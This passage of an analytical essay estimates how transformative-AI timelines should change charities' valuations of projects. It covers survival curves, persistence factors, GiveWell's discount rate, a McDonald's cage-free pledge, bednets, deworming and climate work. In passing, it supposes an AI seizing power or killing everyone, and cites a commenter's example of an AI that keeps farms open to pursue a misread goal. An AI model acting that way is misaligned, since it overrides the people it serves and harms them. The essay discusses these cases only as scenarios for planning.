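| Uncertain hazard averaging 8.3% | 71% | 50% | 19% |
| Constant hazard of 10% | 61% | 30% | 1% |

A constant hazard fitted to the median is close to BROAD for the first twelve years, but by year 50 it leaves only about a third as much expected impact. The 17% depends on the assumption that BROAD's hazard falls after 2038. A constant hazard from then on would give 25% and widen the gap.

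Unlike the uncertain hazard, BROAD's hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can do. It is about 3.5% a year for the first three years, rises to between 6 and 7% by the early 2030s, and falls only after 2038, reaching 1.5% by year 50. The rise reflects the belief that AI is not yet ready to transform the world but may be soon, and the fall reflects the possibility that it is much harder to build than people think. Weitzman's result is therefore of little use to a charity that accepts BROAD for benefits in the next decade, but it becomes important for benefits after 2040.

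The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* converts median forecasts into constant yearly probabilities. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which works out to 3.8% a year over eighteen years. A survey of AI experts with a median of 2059 gives 1.9% by the same method. The post calls this method naive because Cotra's forecast put more of the probability in the later years before 2040 and because the risk does not stop in 2040. It recommends tracking the chance of a major change year by year, as S(t) does.

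### Treating the median as a deadline

A cruder mistake is to plan as if the disruption will come exactly in the median year. Someone who did this with BROAD would count the 30-year project in full until 2038 and ignore it afterwards, for a total of 12 units instead of the correct 15.2. The error seems modest only because two larger errors partly cancel. The planner counts too much before 2038, when there is already a substantial chance of disruption, and too little afterwards, when there is a substantial chance that disruption has not yet happened.

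The errors do not cancel for a project whose benefits all fall on one side of the median. With 2038 as the deadline, none of the animal research's expected 310,000 animals count. A campaign whose benefits all come in 2037 would count in full, although the old world has only about a 50% chance of lasting that long. Delaying those benefits by a year would reduce their expected value only slightly, but they would no longer count in the plan at all.

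In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Ord lists using point estimates without error bars among fourteen common mistakes about timelines. His own median was still 2038 when he recorded the interview in July. He said a project needing five years might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. BROAD gives a loss of 20% and EARLY a loss of 50%, so his range covers much of the disagreement between forecasters. He added that either loss would be easy to accept if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

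Ord was discussing work on AI, where he thinks founding a field or an organisation can have multipliers like these. A malaria charity will seldom find one project a hundred times better than another it would seriously consider, so a 50% loss can determine which project it should choose. The charity therefore has more reason to estimate the curve accurately.

### Counting the same risk twice

If an organisation's discount rate already includes an allowance for upheaval, multiplying by S(t) as well may count AI twice.

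GiveWell's 4% rate is the sum of several parts, which Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a charity analysis group, lists in a table. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026 copy) similarly adds up several parts to get the 3.5% rate that officials use to appraise public projects.

| Part of the rate | GiveWell | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| People become richer, so extra money matters less to them | 1.7% | 2.0% |
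| Impatience | 0% | 0.5% |
| Uncertainty or catastrophe | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Benefits such as lower stress, which compound but are missing from the model | 0.9% | none |
| Total | 4.0% | 3.5% |

The double counting is in the third row. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* describes transformative AI as exactly the kind of major change that GiveWell's 1.4% is meant to cover. If all of the 1.4% stood for AI, counting it again would wrongly remove 13% of a benefit ten years away and 34% of one thirty years away.

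Removing the whole 1.4% would be wrong too, since some of it covers wars, pandemics and other events. The post's author assumed that much of it was unrelated to AI, reasoning that GiveWell would otherwise have named AI. The author therefore subtracted the 1.4% from the naive AI hazard of 3.8% to avoid counting it twice, then rounded the remaining 2.4 points up to 3 to allow for other dangers. This gave the post's alternative rate of 7%.

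The British allowance is harder to break down into parts. The UK government says it covers unpredictable risks that appraisals do not normally include. Freeman and Groom, two economists who have reviewed the guidance, object that it combines very different things, from the end of society to the failure of a single project. A small part of it also reflects the tendency of public projects to pay off best when the economy is already doing well. These figures may change, since IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), by a group of British actuaries, reports that a Treasury-commissioned review of the discount rate was recently published.

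The first row contains a less obvious overlap. GiveWell discounts future income because people will probably be richer and need it less. AI could end a project's usefulness by making the people it helps much richer. A planner who raises the growth forecast because of AI and also treats an AI boom as a disruption counts the same event twice.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an existing rate already covers AI. A constant hazard of 1.4% a year gives a project an 85% chance of reaching 2038 without being upset by anything, including AI. Counting only AI, that chance is 50% under BROAD and 81% even under LATE. A long lag before AI reaches the poorest countries could close some of that gap, but GiveWell would have to argue for such a lag.

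GiveWell's advisers have not urged it to raise its discount rate much. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4%, because it was roughly in line with other estimates. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, then concluded in *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) that GiveWell should raise its total from 4% to 4.3%, but noted enormous uncertainty about the figures. GiveWell calls the rate uncertain and hard to improve on. One of the two researchers who worked on it would have preferred 6%, though she found 4% reasonable.

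A planner who can't tell how much of an allowance is for AI can calculate twice, once with the whole allowance alongside S(t) and once without it. With GiveWell's figures, the two results for a benefit thirty years away differ by about a third. It is worth asking whoever set the rate what they meant it to cover only if the two calculations put different projects ahead.

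## Does a project stop mattering once transformative AI arrives?

The calculations so far count no benefits after the disruption date, which may be too pessimistic. If AI transforms the world in 2038, the animal charity's research might still affect how people treat animals in 2045, though perhaps less than the charity had hoped.

The persistence factor is the fraction of a project's later benefit that remains after the disruption date. Call it f. In year t the project has a chance S(t) of being undisturbed, in which case it produces its full benefit, b(t). Otherwise the disruption has already come and the project produces f × b(t). This gives:

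Expected benefit in year t = b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × f]

Under BROAD, the research has about a 35% chance of reaching 2045 undisturbed. If no benefit survives the disruption, 2045 contributes 17,500 animals, as before. If a quarter survives, the other 65% of cases add about 8,000. If all of it survives, the year contributes the full 50,000 regardless of when AI arrives.

For the research project's full twenty years, the expected number of animals helped is:

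| Curve | Factor of 0 | Factor of 0.25 | Factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 110,000 | 330,000 | 1,000,000 |
| BROAD | 310,000 | 480,000 | 1,000,000 |
| LATE | 610,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |

The factor matters most to people who expect AI early. Under EARLY, a factor of only one eighth doubles the value of the research. The equipment helps 100,000 animals whatever the factor, because it does all its good this year.

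Two details are easy to get wrong. The factor measures the difference that a project makes, and not whether its achievement still exists. If AI leads every farmer to give up cages, a law against cages may remain in force, but the hens would have been free without it and the law's factor is zero. The factor is also an average over every kind of transformed world, including those in which everyone is dead. (It could change over time as well. A company might keep a promise for two years after the disruption but not for twenty, and a careful planner would then use a factor that falls.)

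### Why the default might be zero

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, a memo for Anima International, Vaintrob and West advise charities to count only what a project achieves before AI transforms the world, unless someone has a specific and compelling account of why its effects would continue. They think most projects should start with a factor of about zero for effects after that point.

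Part of Vaintrob and West's case is that today's means of influence would stop working. Campaigns can influence companies because companies have customers to lose, and laws work because courts and inspectors enforce them. An AI that seized power could remove these pressures, and so could a more peaceful change in which human labour lost its economic value and governments reorganised themselves. There might also be no animals left on farms to help. Vaintrob and West expect some new technology to replace farm animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons.

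They also doubt that anyone can tell whether an effect that survived would be good or bad. A rule that helps hens today might do nothing in a transformed world or get in the way of something better. Their default of zero therefore allows for large effects, as long as good and bad ones are about equally likely.

To justify a campaign by its effect on future animals, a charity needs a concrete reason to think that the campaign is more likely to help them than to harm them. People often argue that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs anything a charity can do now. For example, a campaign with a one in a million chance of sparing a trillion animals would spare a million in expectation, ten times what the equipment achieves. Vaintrob and West reject this reasoning because the same campaign might also have a one in a million chance of harming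 a trillion animals, which would cancel the expected benefit. The number of future animals multiplies only the difference between the two chances.

The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If the chance of helping were 1.1 in a million and the chance of harming were 1 in a million, the campaign would still spare 100,000 animals in expectation. But nobody can detect so small a difference, and a charity could just as easily imagine a difference in the other direction. Vaintrob and West's rule is a sensible way to decide what to act on, but it does not prove that the true effect is zero.

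They make exceptions for research on broad strategy and for work that a charity could redirect after the change, such as building flexible skills and resources. They claim only that most current projects have no predictable effect on a transformed world.

### The McDonald's pledge

Vaintrob and West illustrate their advice with McDonald's promise to buy only cage-free eggs. They say a charity that thinks the company will keep the promise for ten years should count only ten years of reduced suffering. Lewis Bollard, who then ran the farm animal welfare programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned this in a comment. He described six possible futures for 2050 and asked in which of them the pledge would still matter. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied with rough probabilities.

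| The world in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter, according to Bollard? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| Humans remain, but they eat entirely different food | No | 15% |
| Society changes radically, and people no longer want McDonald's or can't afford it | No | Low |
| Society changes radically, but McDonald's survives | Probably | Low |
| AGI changes the world about as much as the internet did | Yes | About 0% |
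| Nobody has built AGI | Yes | 15% |

Bollard did not think the first three futures were obviously more likely than the last three, so he saw no reason for a charity to discount the later benefits to about zero. People might still want cheap, familiar food in a very strange world. Even if McDonald's fired all its staff, he saw no clear reason for it to go back to caged hens.

West answered that he was warning against assuming that McDonald's promise would keep its value, not predicting that the company would break it. Companies already treat a 40% rise in egg prices as enough of an excuse to abandon their pledges, and the collapse of the existing economic order would give them a stronger one. Even if McDonald's still felt bound, once restaurants could run without people, someone would probably soon find a more profitable method than battery cages. The pledge would then be irrelevant, although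 the new method might be even crueller. West added that he did not hold any of these views strongly and that someone might yet find a good argument that the pledge would survive.

Dickens found West's side more convincing. He argued that AGI would at least mean running many copies of the world's best researchers, which would almost certainly matter more than the internet. He expected life ten years after transformative AI to be as unfamiliar to us as McDonald's would be to medieval people. Michael St Jules expected slower change. He argued that most of the same people would still be alive after ten years, with the tastes they grew up with, and that values tend to change when older generations die. If AI also extends lifespans, old habits might last even longer.

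But St Jules also gave a reason to value the pledge less even if McDonald's survives. If AI makes people very rich, they may not notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and cages could disappear without any pledge. Advocates who had made money from AI might even pay farmers to switch.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the survival probability with the persistence factor. Futures in which AGI changes little or never arrives involve no disruption, so they count toward the survival probability, not the persistence factor. Bollard gave no numbers, but if all six futures are equally likely, the chance of no disruption by 2050 is one third. McDonald's survives in one of the four transformed futures, so the persistence factor is at most 0.25, and the pledge keeps up to half of its value for 2050.

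Dickens's figures give only a 15% chance of no disruption and leave 5% for the two futures he called unlikely. Even if all of that 5% went to the world where McDonald's survives, the factor would be about 0.06 and the pledge would keep 20% of its value. The gap between 50% and 20% comes mostly from different estimates of how likely a transformation is by 2050, and less from different views of what it would do to the pledge. A comment by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff also depends more on the likelihood of a transformation than on its effect on the pledge. He gave a chance of over 50% that AGI's impact is either more than ten years away or not very radical.

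### Would AI solve the problem first?

In their July 2025 article for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author were less willing to dismiss later benefits. They replied separately to the arguments that AI will solve the problems, make them irrelevant through a catastrophe, or make current plans obsolete.

They wrote most about whether AI would solve the problems, and complained that people who expect this seldom explain how. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they pointed out that people still have to produce and adopt a solution after someone invents it. An AI that obeys human laws would also have to work within laws that block good solutions. The argument that AI will solve these problems would also imply that it can solve AI safety, yet few people conclude that safety research is useless.

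Clatterbuck and her co-author proposed a test for deciding which problems AI could solve. A planner lists what success requires in four areas: innovation, economics, politics and law, and culture. A problem that needs progress in several of these areas is harder for AI to solve alone. The planner then considers how good AI is likely to be in each area. The two researchers were most confident about innovation, fairly hopeful about economics, and much less sure about politics and culture. Finally, the planner checks whether AI would also help the project's opponents.

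New malaria drugs do well on this test, since they depend heavily on innovation and no industry profits from malaria. Even so, delivering treatment takes political support. HIV treatments are highly effective, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. Factory farming does badly. AI might invent cheap cultivated meat, but shoppers would have to accept it, and meat companies would be using AI too. AI that serves what people currently want might even make factory farms cheaper and larger.

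One reader disputed the claim that replacing farm animals would take years even with the right technology, arguing that superhuman AI could design far better factories and newly rich investors could build many of them at once, so the job might take only a couple of years. One of the Rethink researchers conceded this and relied mainly on culture and law instead. That argument is weaker than it looks if society itself changes. A commenter on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* complained that such analyses assume politics would stay the same even when AI outperforms most people at everything and nearly everyone is out of work. The post's author accepted that most of its conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after AGI.

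Forecasts of what AI will do to factory farming differ widely. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another forum post, gives an 80% chance that transformative AI makes cultivated meat possible and a 40% chance that, if it does, cultivated meat or another technology without living animals supplies most meat. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance that factory farms become obsolete. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had used 80% and 70% for the same two steps, which gives 56%, while Matt Reardon was about 99% sure that factory farming would end.

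The lower estimate depends on the argument that the robots and cheap materials that make cultivated meat affordable would also make ordinary meat cheaper. A rich person would not care whether a year's meat cost $10 or $10.25, so people would choose the kind they liked, and only 13% of current consumers would prefer cultivated meat.

This holds only if humans as we know them continue to exist, which the post assumes. One of the two people who wrote the shallow review replied that most people in AI safety expect humans to stop being the main force in the world even if things go well. A company that wanted to mine Venus, for example, would send robots, which don't eat meat. This argument is strong for other planets but weaker for Earth, where a minority of humans might go on farming for a long time. In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate, *AGI & Animals*, on whether AGI that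 goes well for humans would also go well for animals. One participant read the final vote as a slight majority against, with a lot of uncertainty.

A charity's project can keep helping after AGI only if the problem it addresses survives, but it may stop helping even then. For example, factory farms could last for a century after AGI even if McDonald's stopped honoring its pledge in the first week. The solvability test therefore gives an upper limit on the persistence factor, and the charity still has to ask whether its own project would continue to help.

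### Catastrophe and obsolescence

The argument from catastrophe is simpler to put into the formula, because the persistence factor is zero if AI kills everyone. Clatterbuck and her co-author replied that if there is a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, most of the value of other work remains. They added that in some bad futures people survive under a permanent tyranny or with far more factory farming, and that work against those outcomes becomes more important. But the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe includes worlds in which AI disrupts the project in other ways.

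The last argument is that nobody can plan for what comes after AI, so charities should save their resources and wait for things to settle. Clatterbuck and her co-author pointed out that one can nearly always learn more by waiting, and that a cause loses its experts if everyone stops work. They also thought some knowledge would last. AI might change which farming reforms are cheapest, but is less likely to change whether chickens can suffer or what hurts them.

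They then made an argument that resembles Vaintrob and West's but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a charity has no idea how AI will affect its work, they said, the ways AI could help and hinder may cancel out, leaving the current plan as the best bet. In the formula, the unknowns would then balance around a factor of one. Vaintrob and West also think the unknown effects cancel, but around a factor of zero, meaning that a project is worth about nothing after the change.

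How much a project matters after transformative AI arrives depends on what AI changes. Suppose a law against cages stays in force and AI either raises or lowers the number of hens. The law then helps more hens or fewer, and if both changes are equally likely, its expected benefit is about the same as it would be without AI. If AI might remove the legislature, the farms or the hens, there are many ways for the law to become useless and few for it to become twice as useful. For most projects that depend on particular companies or governments, the expected benefit should therefore be much lower than it would be without AI.

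Bertrand Russell's failed prediction about nuclear weapons is also relevant here. Clatterbuck and her co-author noted that earlier progress in conventional weapons, statecraft and international agreements remained important even in war and diplomacy, the fields that the bomb changed most. This is some evidence that earlier work can still matter after a revolutionary technology arrives. But the world war that Russell feared did not happen, so his mistake is better evidence about how likely a disruption is than about how much would survive one.

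### Laws and values that become entrenched

A factor above one means that a project does more good after the disruption than it would have done without the disruption. This could happen through lock-in, where AI makes a law or a moral view much harder to change. William MacAskill describes several ways lock-in could occur in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

His main example is a constitution that AI enforces. A dominant government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI control of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution. The government would store copies of the original AGI in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all. Someone would periodically reload an original copy to check whether the working versions had drifted. Two countries could enforce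 a treaty in a similar way.

Values could also outlast the people who now hold them. New generations have usually replaced old views, but rulers who never died could keep theirs indefinitely. People might also be able to choose the values of the artificial minds they create, or fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence could change them. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough that present choices could affect the very long run.

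Ordinary laws are a useful comparison. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares American state policies that barely passed a referendum with ones that barely failed, using more than 800 close votes since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the losers, many of which had passed at a later attempt. Winning the vote therefore raised the chance that the policy was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points.

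Suppose that an AI-enforced constitution froze the laws soon after such a vote, so that every winner stayed in force and no loser ever passed. Winning would then make a difference of 100 points, and the factor for the hundredth year would be 2.5. If there is only a 10% chance of such a freeze, and the law has no effect in other transformed worlds, the average factor is 0.25. It exceeds one only if the chance of a freeze is above 40%. (The formula also misses any benefits that continue after the project would normally have ended, because b(t) is zero by then. A planner has to add those separately.)

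If the factor is above one, an early disruption makes a project more valuable. At a factor of 2, the charity's research would help about 1.9 million animals under EARLY and 1.4 million under LATE.

A cause can become more promising without raising the factor for today's projects. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) suggests that a technical route to meat without slaughter could make work against factory farming two to ten times more cost-effective. Most of that gain would go to work done after the breakthrough. A project begun now would benefit only if it helps prepare for the breakthrough, for example by ensuring that cultivated meat can be certified as halal on a large scale.

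The factor is negative if a project does harm after the disruption. West gave the example of the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which says that every being has a right not to have its genetic structure modified in a way that threatens its healthy functioning. If the declaration became permanent, it might stop people from altering farm animals to feel less pain, even though it sounds kind to animals. Another commenter imagined an AI with the goal of reducing the suffering of farmed animals that keeps farms open because it could not pursue its goal without them. Dickens replied that an AI that misunderstood its instructions so badly would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway. That answers the commenter's example but not West's, because people can write a bad rule and enforce it faithfully.

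Even a modest negative factor can reverse a decision. With a factor of −0.25, the research would still help about 140,000 animals in expectation under BROAD, but under EARLY it would, on net, harm the equivalent of about 110,000.

Vaintrob and West think the most promising research in this area is looking for dangerous rules before they become permanent. The American government already buys surplus farm produce, so farmers can earn money from animals that nobody wants to eat. If AI enforced a similar law indefinitely, farms might keep raising animals after everyone had stopped eating meat. A campaign that prevented such a law could have a factor well above one. However, Vaintrob and West did not know of any concrete opportunities ready for large amounts of money.

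### What would justify a factor above zero?

Evidence that a project lasts in ordinary times doesn't show that it will still matter after transformative AI arrives. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. An upheaval that reopened every political question might bring that attention back. He acknowledges that transformative AI could make a policy stop mattering even while it remains law. His data still give a reason to rank laws above corporate promises, which he guesses are less durable. Vaintrob and West also consider parts of American law unusually likely to survive the change.

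Researchers could get better evidence from earlier shocks by checking which animal welfare laws survived a revolution or the collapse of a state, and which corporate pledges survived a takeover or a sudden rise in costs. Some companies gave up cage-free pledges when eggs became expensive, which is a small piece of evidence against a high factor for pledges. None of these shocks is as large as the arrival of transformative AI would be, so even a good survival record would support a factor somewhat above 0, but not close to 1.

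Without direct evidence, a planner can estimate the factor by multiplying the chances that each necessary condition holds. For its research, the animal charity might give a 50% chance that humans still run the world after the disruption and, if they do, a 68% chance that they still farm animals, following the more pessimistic forum post. Even then, the research might not be needed, because AI could probably rediscover most of the findings within weeks, though Clatterbuck and her co-author think AI may at first depend on people to collect data from farms. If the charity gives a 20% chance that its findings still make a difference, the factor is about 0.07.

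That adds about 60,000 animals to the research's expected impact under EARLY and nearly 50,000 under BROAD. The 20% is little more than a guess, and the charity should subtract something for the chance that the research's findings do harm. A factor this small would not close a large gap between two projects, but the research and the equipment are almost level under EARLY when the factor is zero, so even a rough estimate is worth making in that case.

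## How much do health, development and climate projects depend on later decades?

Real health and climate projects have more complicated payoff profiles than the ones invented for the animal charity's equipment and research. A bednet, for example, can look like one of the fastest projects to produce its benefits if the planner counts the deaths it averts, or one of the slowest if the planner counts the years that the saved children go on to live.

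The table below applies EARLY and BROAD to several projects, with persistence factors of 0 and 0.25 and no lag between the AI event and the disruption. Each figure is the share of the undisturbed benefit expected to remain. The timing for nets and deworming follows GiveWell's estimates, except for the assumption that a saved child lives another 70 years. The timings for the other projects are rough assumptions.

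| Project | When the benefit arrives | EARLY, factor 0 | BROAD, factor 0 | EARLY, factor 0.25 | BROAD, factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, counting deaths averted | Next 2 years | 90% | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Bednets, counting years lived | Next 70 years | 15% | 32% | 36% | 49% |
| Cash transfers | 60% in the first year, 40% over the next 10 | 76% | 89% | 82% | 92% |
| Deworming | Years 8 to 48, discounted at 4% a year | 14% | 36% | 36% | 52% |
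| Vaccine research | Years 10 to 30 | 14% | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| Climate adaptation | Next 10 years | 56% | 79% | 67% | 85% |
| Cutting emissions | Next 100 years | 11% | 26% | 33% | 44% |

### Bednets and the later life of a saved child

GiveWell estimates in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) that a net gives effective protection for around two years in most countries, although campaigns usually hand out new ones every three years. In GiveWell's model for Uganda, 59% of the benefit comes from averting deaths among children under five, 9% from averting deaths among older people, and 32% from the extra income that protected children earn later in life.

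The income is clearly a slow benefit. If it starts in fifteen years, lasts for forty and stops at the disruption, only 9% of it remains under EARLY and 27% under BROAD. Averted deaths are harder to classify as fast or slow. If a net saves a child who would have died of malaria in 2027, it has prevented that death by 2028, but most of the years of life the child gains are still to come. Counting only the first five years of a seventy-year life includes 7% of its value, and counting ten years includes 14%. The share under EARLY is close to 14%, because EARLY leaves about ten years on average before the disruption.

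For the whole Ugandan programme, the choice between these two ways of counting matters more than the choice of curve. Nets keep 64% of their value under EARLY and 74% under BROAD if the benefit is a death averted, but only 13% and 30% if it is years of life before the disruption.

GiveWell's figures do not settle whether the value of averting a death depends on the years of life that follow. GiveWell measures benefits in units equal to doubling one person's spending for one year, and assigns 116 units to averting the death of a child under five but 73 to averting the death of someone older. The difference makes most sense if the years ahead matter, since a young child loses more of them. Yet GiveWell (2020), a rough internal note on the discount rate, says that GiveWell does not discount the benefit of averting deaths. Joshi objects that GiveWell inconsistently applies its allowance for upheaval,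 1.4% a year, to some outcomes and not others. Applying that rate to seventy years of life would reduce their total value by 36%.

But there is a good reason to treat lives and incomes differently. The upheavals GiveWell had in mind include changes in the structure of the economy and political instability as well as catastrophe. Many of these could wipe out a worker's extra earnings without killing the worker, so only the part of the allowance that covers deadly events should reduce the years of life.

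The same distinction applies to AI. Counting none of a saved child's years after the disruption makes sense if AI kills the child or makes the child's later life worth nothing, but much less sense if AI cures malaria and makes everyone rich. A cage-free law stops making a difference once farmers would have given up cages anyway, whereas a child saved from malaria in 2027 would have died without help, even if a cure is found in 2035. Vaintrob and West ask for a specific reason to think that a project's effects will outlast the change, and saving a child provides one because the child is still alive afterwards.

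A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* suggested that life-saving charities should discount only for extinction or a global catastrophe, and that AI might even make a saved life more valuable by making it longer or better. The post's author liked the point and wondered whether even a small chance of a world without ageing already puts the life expectancy of someone alive today above 100 years.

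The next table shows how much the child's future matters. It gives the expected years of life gained by averting a death now, for a child who would otherwise have had seventy more years.

| What the disruption does to the child | EARLY | BROAD |
|---|---|---|
| The child dies | 10 years | 22 years |
| The child lives a normal lifespan | 70 years | 70 years |
| The child lives 70 years longer than normal | 138 years | 131 years |

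The bottom row falls short of 140 years because the disruption may not come in the child's lifetime. If, for illustration, a disruption has a 30% chance of killing the child, a 50% chance of leaving the lifespan unchanged and a 20% chance of adding the extra 70 years, the expected total is 66 years under EARLY and 68 under BROAD. Both are only slightly below the 70 that a planner who ignored AI would use. The two totals are close, even though the disruption probably comes much sooner under EARLY, because the possible gain almost cancels the possible loss.

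This calculation treats all years as equally good, but they might not be. A child who survives into a permanent tyranny, or into a poor country that AI has shut out of the world economy, could have a much worse life than one who grows up today. Someone who gives no weight to life extension and expects AI to kill most people would get a result close to the top row.

A planner in that position has less reason to favour infants. If everyone dies at the disruption, an infant has about 10 years left under EARLY, and an adult who would otherwise have 35 has about 9. This matters for grants that save people of different ages. In *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell expects a December 2024 grant for mosquito nets to avert the deaths of about 17,000 children under five and 10,000 older people.

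Estimates of years of life saved can also be too high if repeated programmes keep saving the same high-risk children, because adding seventy years for each death averted then counts some lives more than once. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* estimates that, in the worst case, the programmes save 80% fewer lives in total than modelled. GiveWell's best guess is an error of only about 10%, because deaths are concentrated in the first year or two of life.

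### Cash and deworming

GiveWell uses cash transfers as its benchmark for comparing programmes. Families spend much of the money at once and invest some of it, for instance in livestock or an iron roof that saves on repairs. If such investments provide 40% of the benefit, spread evenly over ten years, cash transfers keep 76% of their value under EARLY and 89% under BROAD.

In 2023 GiveWell estimated that nets in Uganda did 15.5 times as much good per dollar as cash. After the AI adjustment, the multiple is about 13 under either curve if the planner counts deaths averted. If the planner counts only the years before the disruption, it falls to about 2.7 under EARLY and 5.3 under BROAD. Even on the least favourable count, nets do more good per dollar than cash, so a donor who already preferred them has no reason to switch.

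Deworming depends more on later decades. The drugs cost around $0.50 per person treated, but they rarely save lives, and *Combination Deworming* (GiveWell, 2013, updated 2025) finds little evidence that they improve general health in the short term. The case for deworming depends on treated children earning more as adults. The evidence that they do comes mainly from one series of experiments in Kenya. In the ten-year follow-up, people from the schools treated earlier worked and earned more, largely because more of them had moved into manufacturing.

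In GiveWell's model, a child dewormed in 2026 would gain nothing until 2034. If benefits end at the disruption, 14% of the modelled value remains under EARLY and 36% under BROAD. GiveWell's 4% discount rate already includes 1.4 percentage points for upheaval. If the planner removes those points to avoid double counting, deworming keeps 18% of GiveWell's current estimate under EARLY and 47% under BROAD.

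GiveWell's critics have mostly proposed smaller changes. Joshi recommends a rate of 4.8%, which would reduce deworming's value by about 15%, whereas BROAD reduces it by 53%. The 7% rate in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* would reduce it by 45 to 46%, which is much closer to BROAD's figure. Someone who finds EARLY convincing would have to reduce deworming's value by considerably more than either proposal does.

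Deworming would keep more of its value if AI took a long time to reach rural Kenya. With ten undisturbed years after the AI event and the 4% rate unchanged, it keeps 39% under EARLY and 59% under BROAD. A commenter on the forum post objected that transformative AI could take years to affect the poorest countries much. The post's author granted that this weakened the argument but did not expect the lag to be long enough to change the discount rate greatly.

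GiveWell's own formula offers one way to estimate how much the extra income would still matter after the disruption. GiveWell assumes that an extra 1% of income does less good for a richer person, and it uses an elasticity of 1.59 to set how fast the benefit falls as income rises. If AI made a Kenyan worker ten times richer than she would otherwise have been, and deworming still raised her income by the same percentage, the gain would be worth 10 to the power of −0.59, or about 26%, of what it would have been worth without AI. That is close to the factor of 0.25 in the table, which brings deworming up to 36% under EARLY and 52% under BROAD.

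But 0.25 is probably too generous, because it assumes that a healthier childhood still leads to higher earnings. If machines do the factory work, the move into manufacturing that raised incomes in Kenya may not be open to the next group of children. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health?*, a forum post, argues more optimistically that rapid growth would leave less reason to fund deworming or other programmes that slowly improve people's economic position. The case for these programmes could also weaken if AI takes people's jobs and they remain poor, because they would need the money badly but better health as a child wouldn't necessarily help them earn it.

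School programmes depend on later decades when their main modelled benefit is adult income. A school meal also feeds a hungry child today, and that benefit is no more exposed to what happens decades later than a cash transfer is.

### Vaccine and drug research

Suppose a grant for vaccine research leads to the first doses in ten years, and the vaccine then averts the same number of deaths each year for twenty years. With a factor of zero, 14% of the benefit remains under EARLY and 36% under BROAD, similar to the results for deworming.

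AI might speed up the research. If the first doses came after five years instead of ten, with the same twenty years of use, the shares would rise to 21% and 46%. The gain is limited because most of the vaccine's benefit would still come after the disruption expected under EARLY. Progress fast enough to shorten the research by five years would also suggest that the disruption was closer than the curve implied.

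It is also unclear whether AI can save five years. Deena Mousa, a programme officer at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set out the possibilities in a June 2026 call for proposals. One is a "compressed 21st century", in which AI packs decades of biological progress into a few years. In another, AI greatly speeds up reading the literature, choosing biological targets and designing molecules, but does much less for laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. A vaccine would then be invented sooner but still have to wait for trials.

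The value of a research grant therefore depends on which stage of research it funds. A grant to search for a promising molecule may achieve nothing lasting if an AI could find the same one in an afternoon a few years later. A grant to build trial sites in poor countries could become more useful, because there would be more candidate vaccines and too few places to test them. If the sites did twice as much good after the disruption as they would have without it, AI would raise the grant's expected benefit by 86% under EARLY and 64% under BROAD.

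A factor of 2 is optimistic, since it must average over futures in which everyone dies or AI finds a way to test vaccines without trial sites. Still, Mousa names trial infrastructure, regulatory capacity and data on underrepresented populations as investments that could matter if AI leads to new vaccines and that take a long time to build. If a funder waited for the AI breakthrough before paying for them, they would still be years from completion when the new vaccines arrived.

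### Cutting emissions and adapting to the climate

Carbon dioxide released this year will keep warming the planet for centuries. If the damage avoided by cutting emissions is spread evenly over a hundred years, only 11% of it falls before the disruption under EARLY and 26% under BROAD. These shares are probably too high, since the damage from each tonne is likely to grow as the world warms and there is more property to lose.

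Adaptation can work much sooner. A flood-warning system that starts at once and lasts for ten years keeps 56% of its benefit under EARLY and 79% under BROAD, which is five times and three times the share for cutting emissions. (A sea wall built for the storms of 2080 is also adaptation, and it is as slow as anything in the table.)

However, the factor for an emissions cut should probably be above zero. An avoided tonne of carbon stays out of the air even if the government changes, whereas a company can break a pledge to buy cage-free eggs. The cut could become irrelevant if no one is left to harm or if removing carbon becomes cheap. Once removal is possible on a large enough scale, avoiding a tonne today is worth no more than the cost of removing one later. If AI cut that cost to a tenth of the damage a tonne causes, the factor would be at most 0.1 from then on.

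Much climate philanthropy pays for advocacy rather than direct emissions cuts, which adds a delay before emissions fall. A campaign for a clean-energy law first has to win, and the law then has to change what people build. If AI disrupts the politics before the law takes effect, the campaign may not prevent any emissions.

Founders Pledge, which runs one of the main climate funds in effective altruism, already considers timing for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum post *Updates on the FP Climate Fund* describes a trade-off between strengthening new organisations and acting before countries lock themselves into carbon-heavy infrastructure such as power stations, after which advocacy achieves less.

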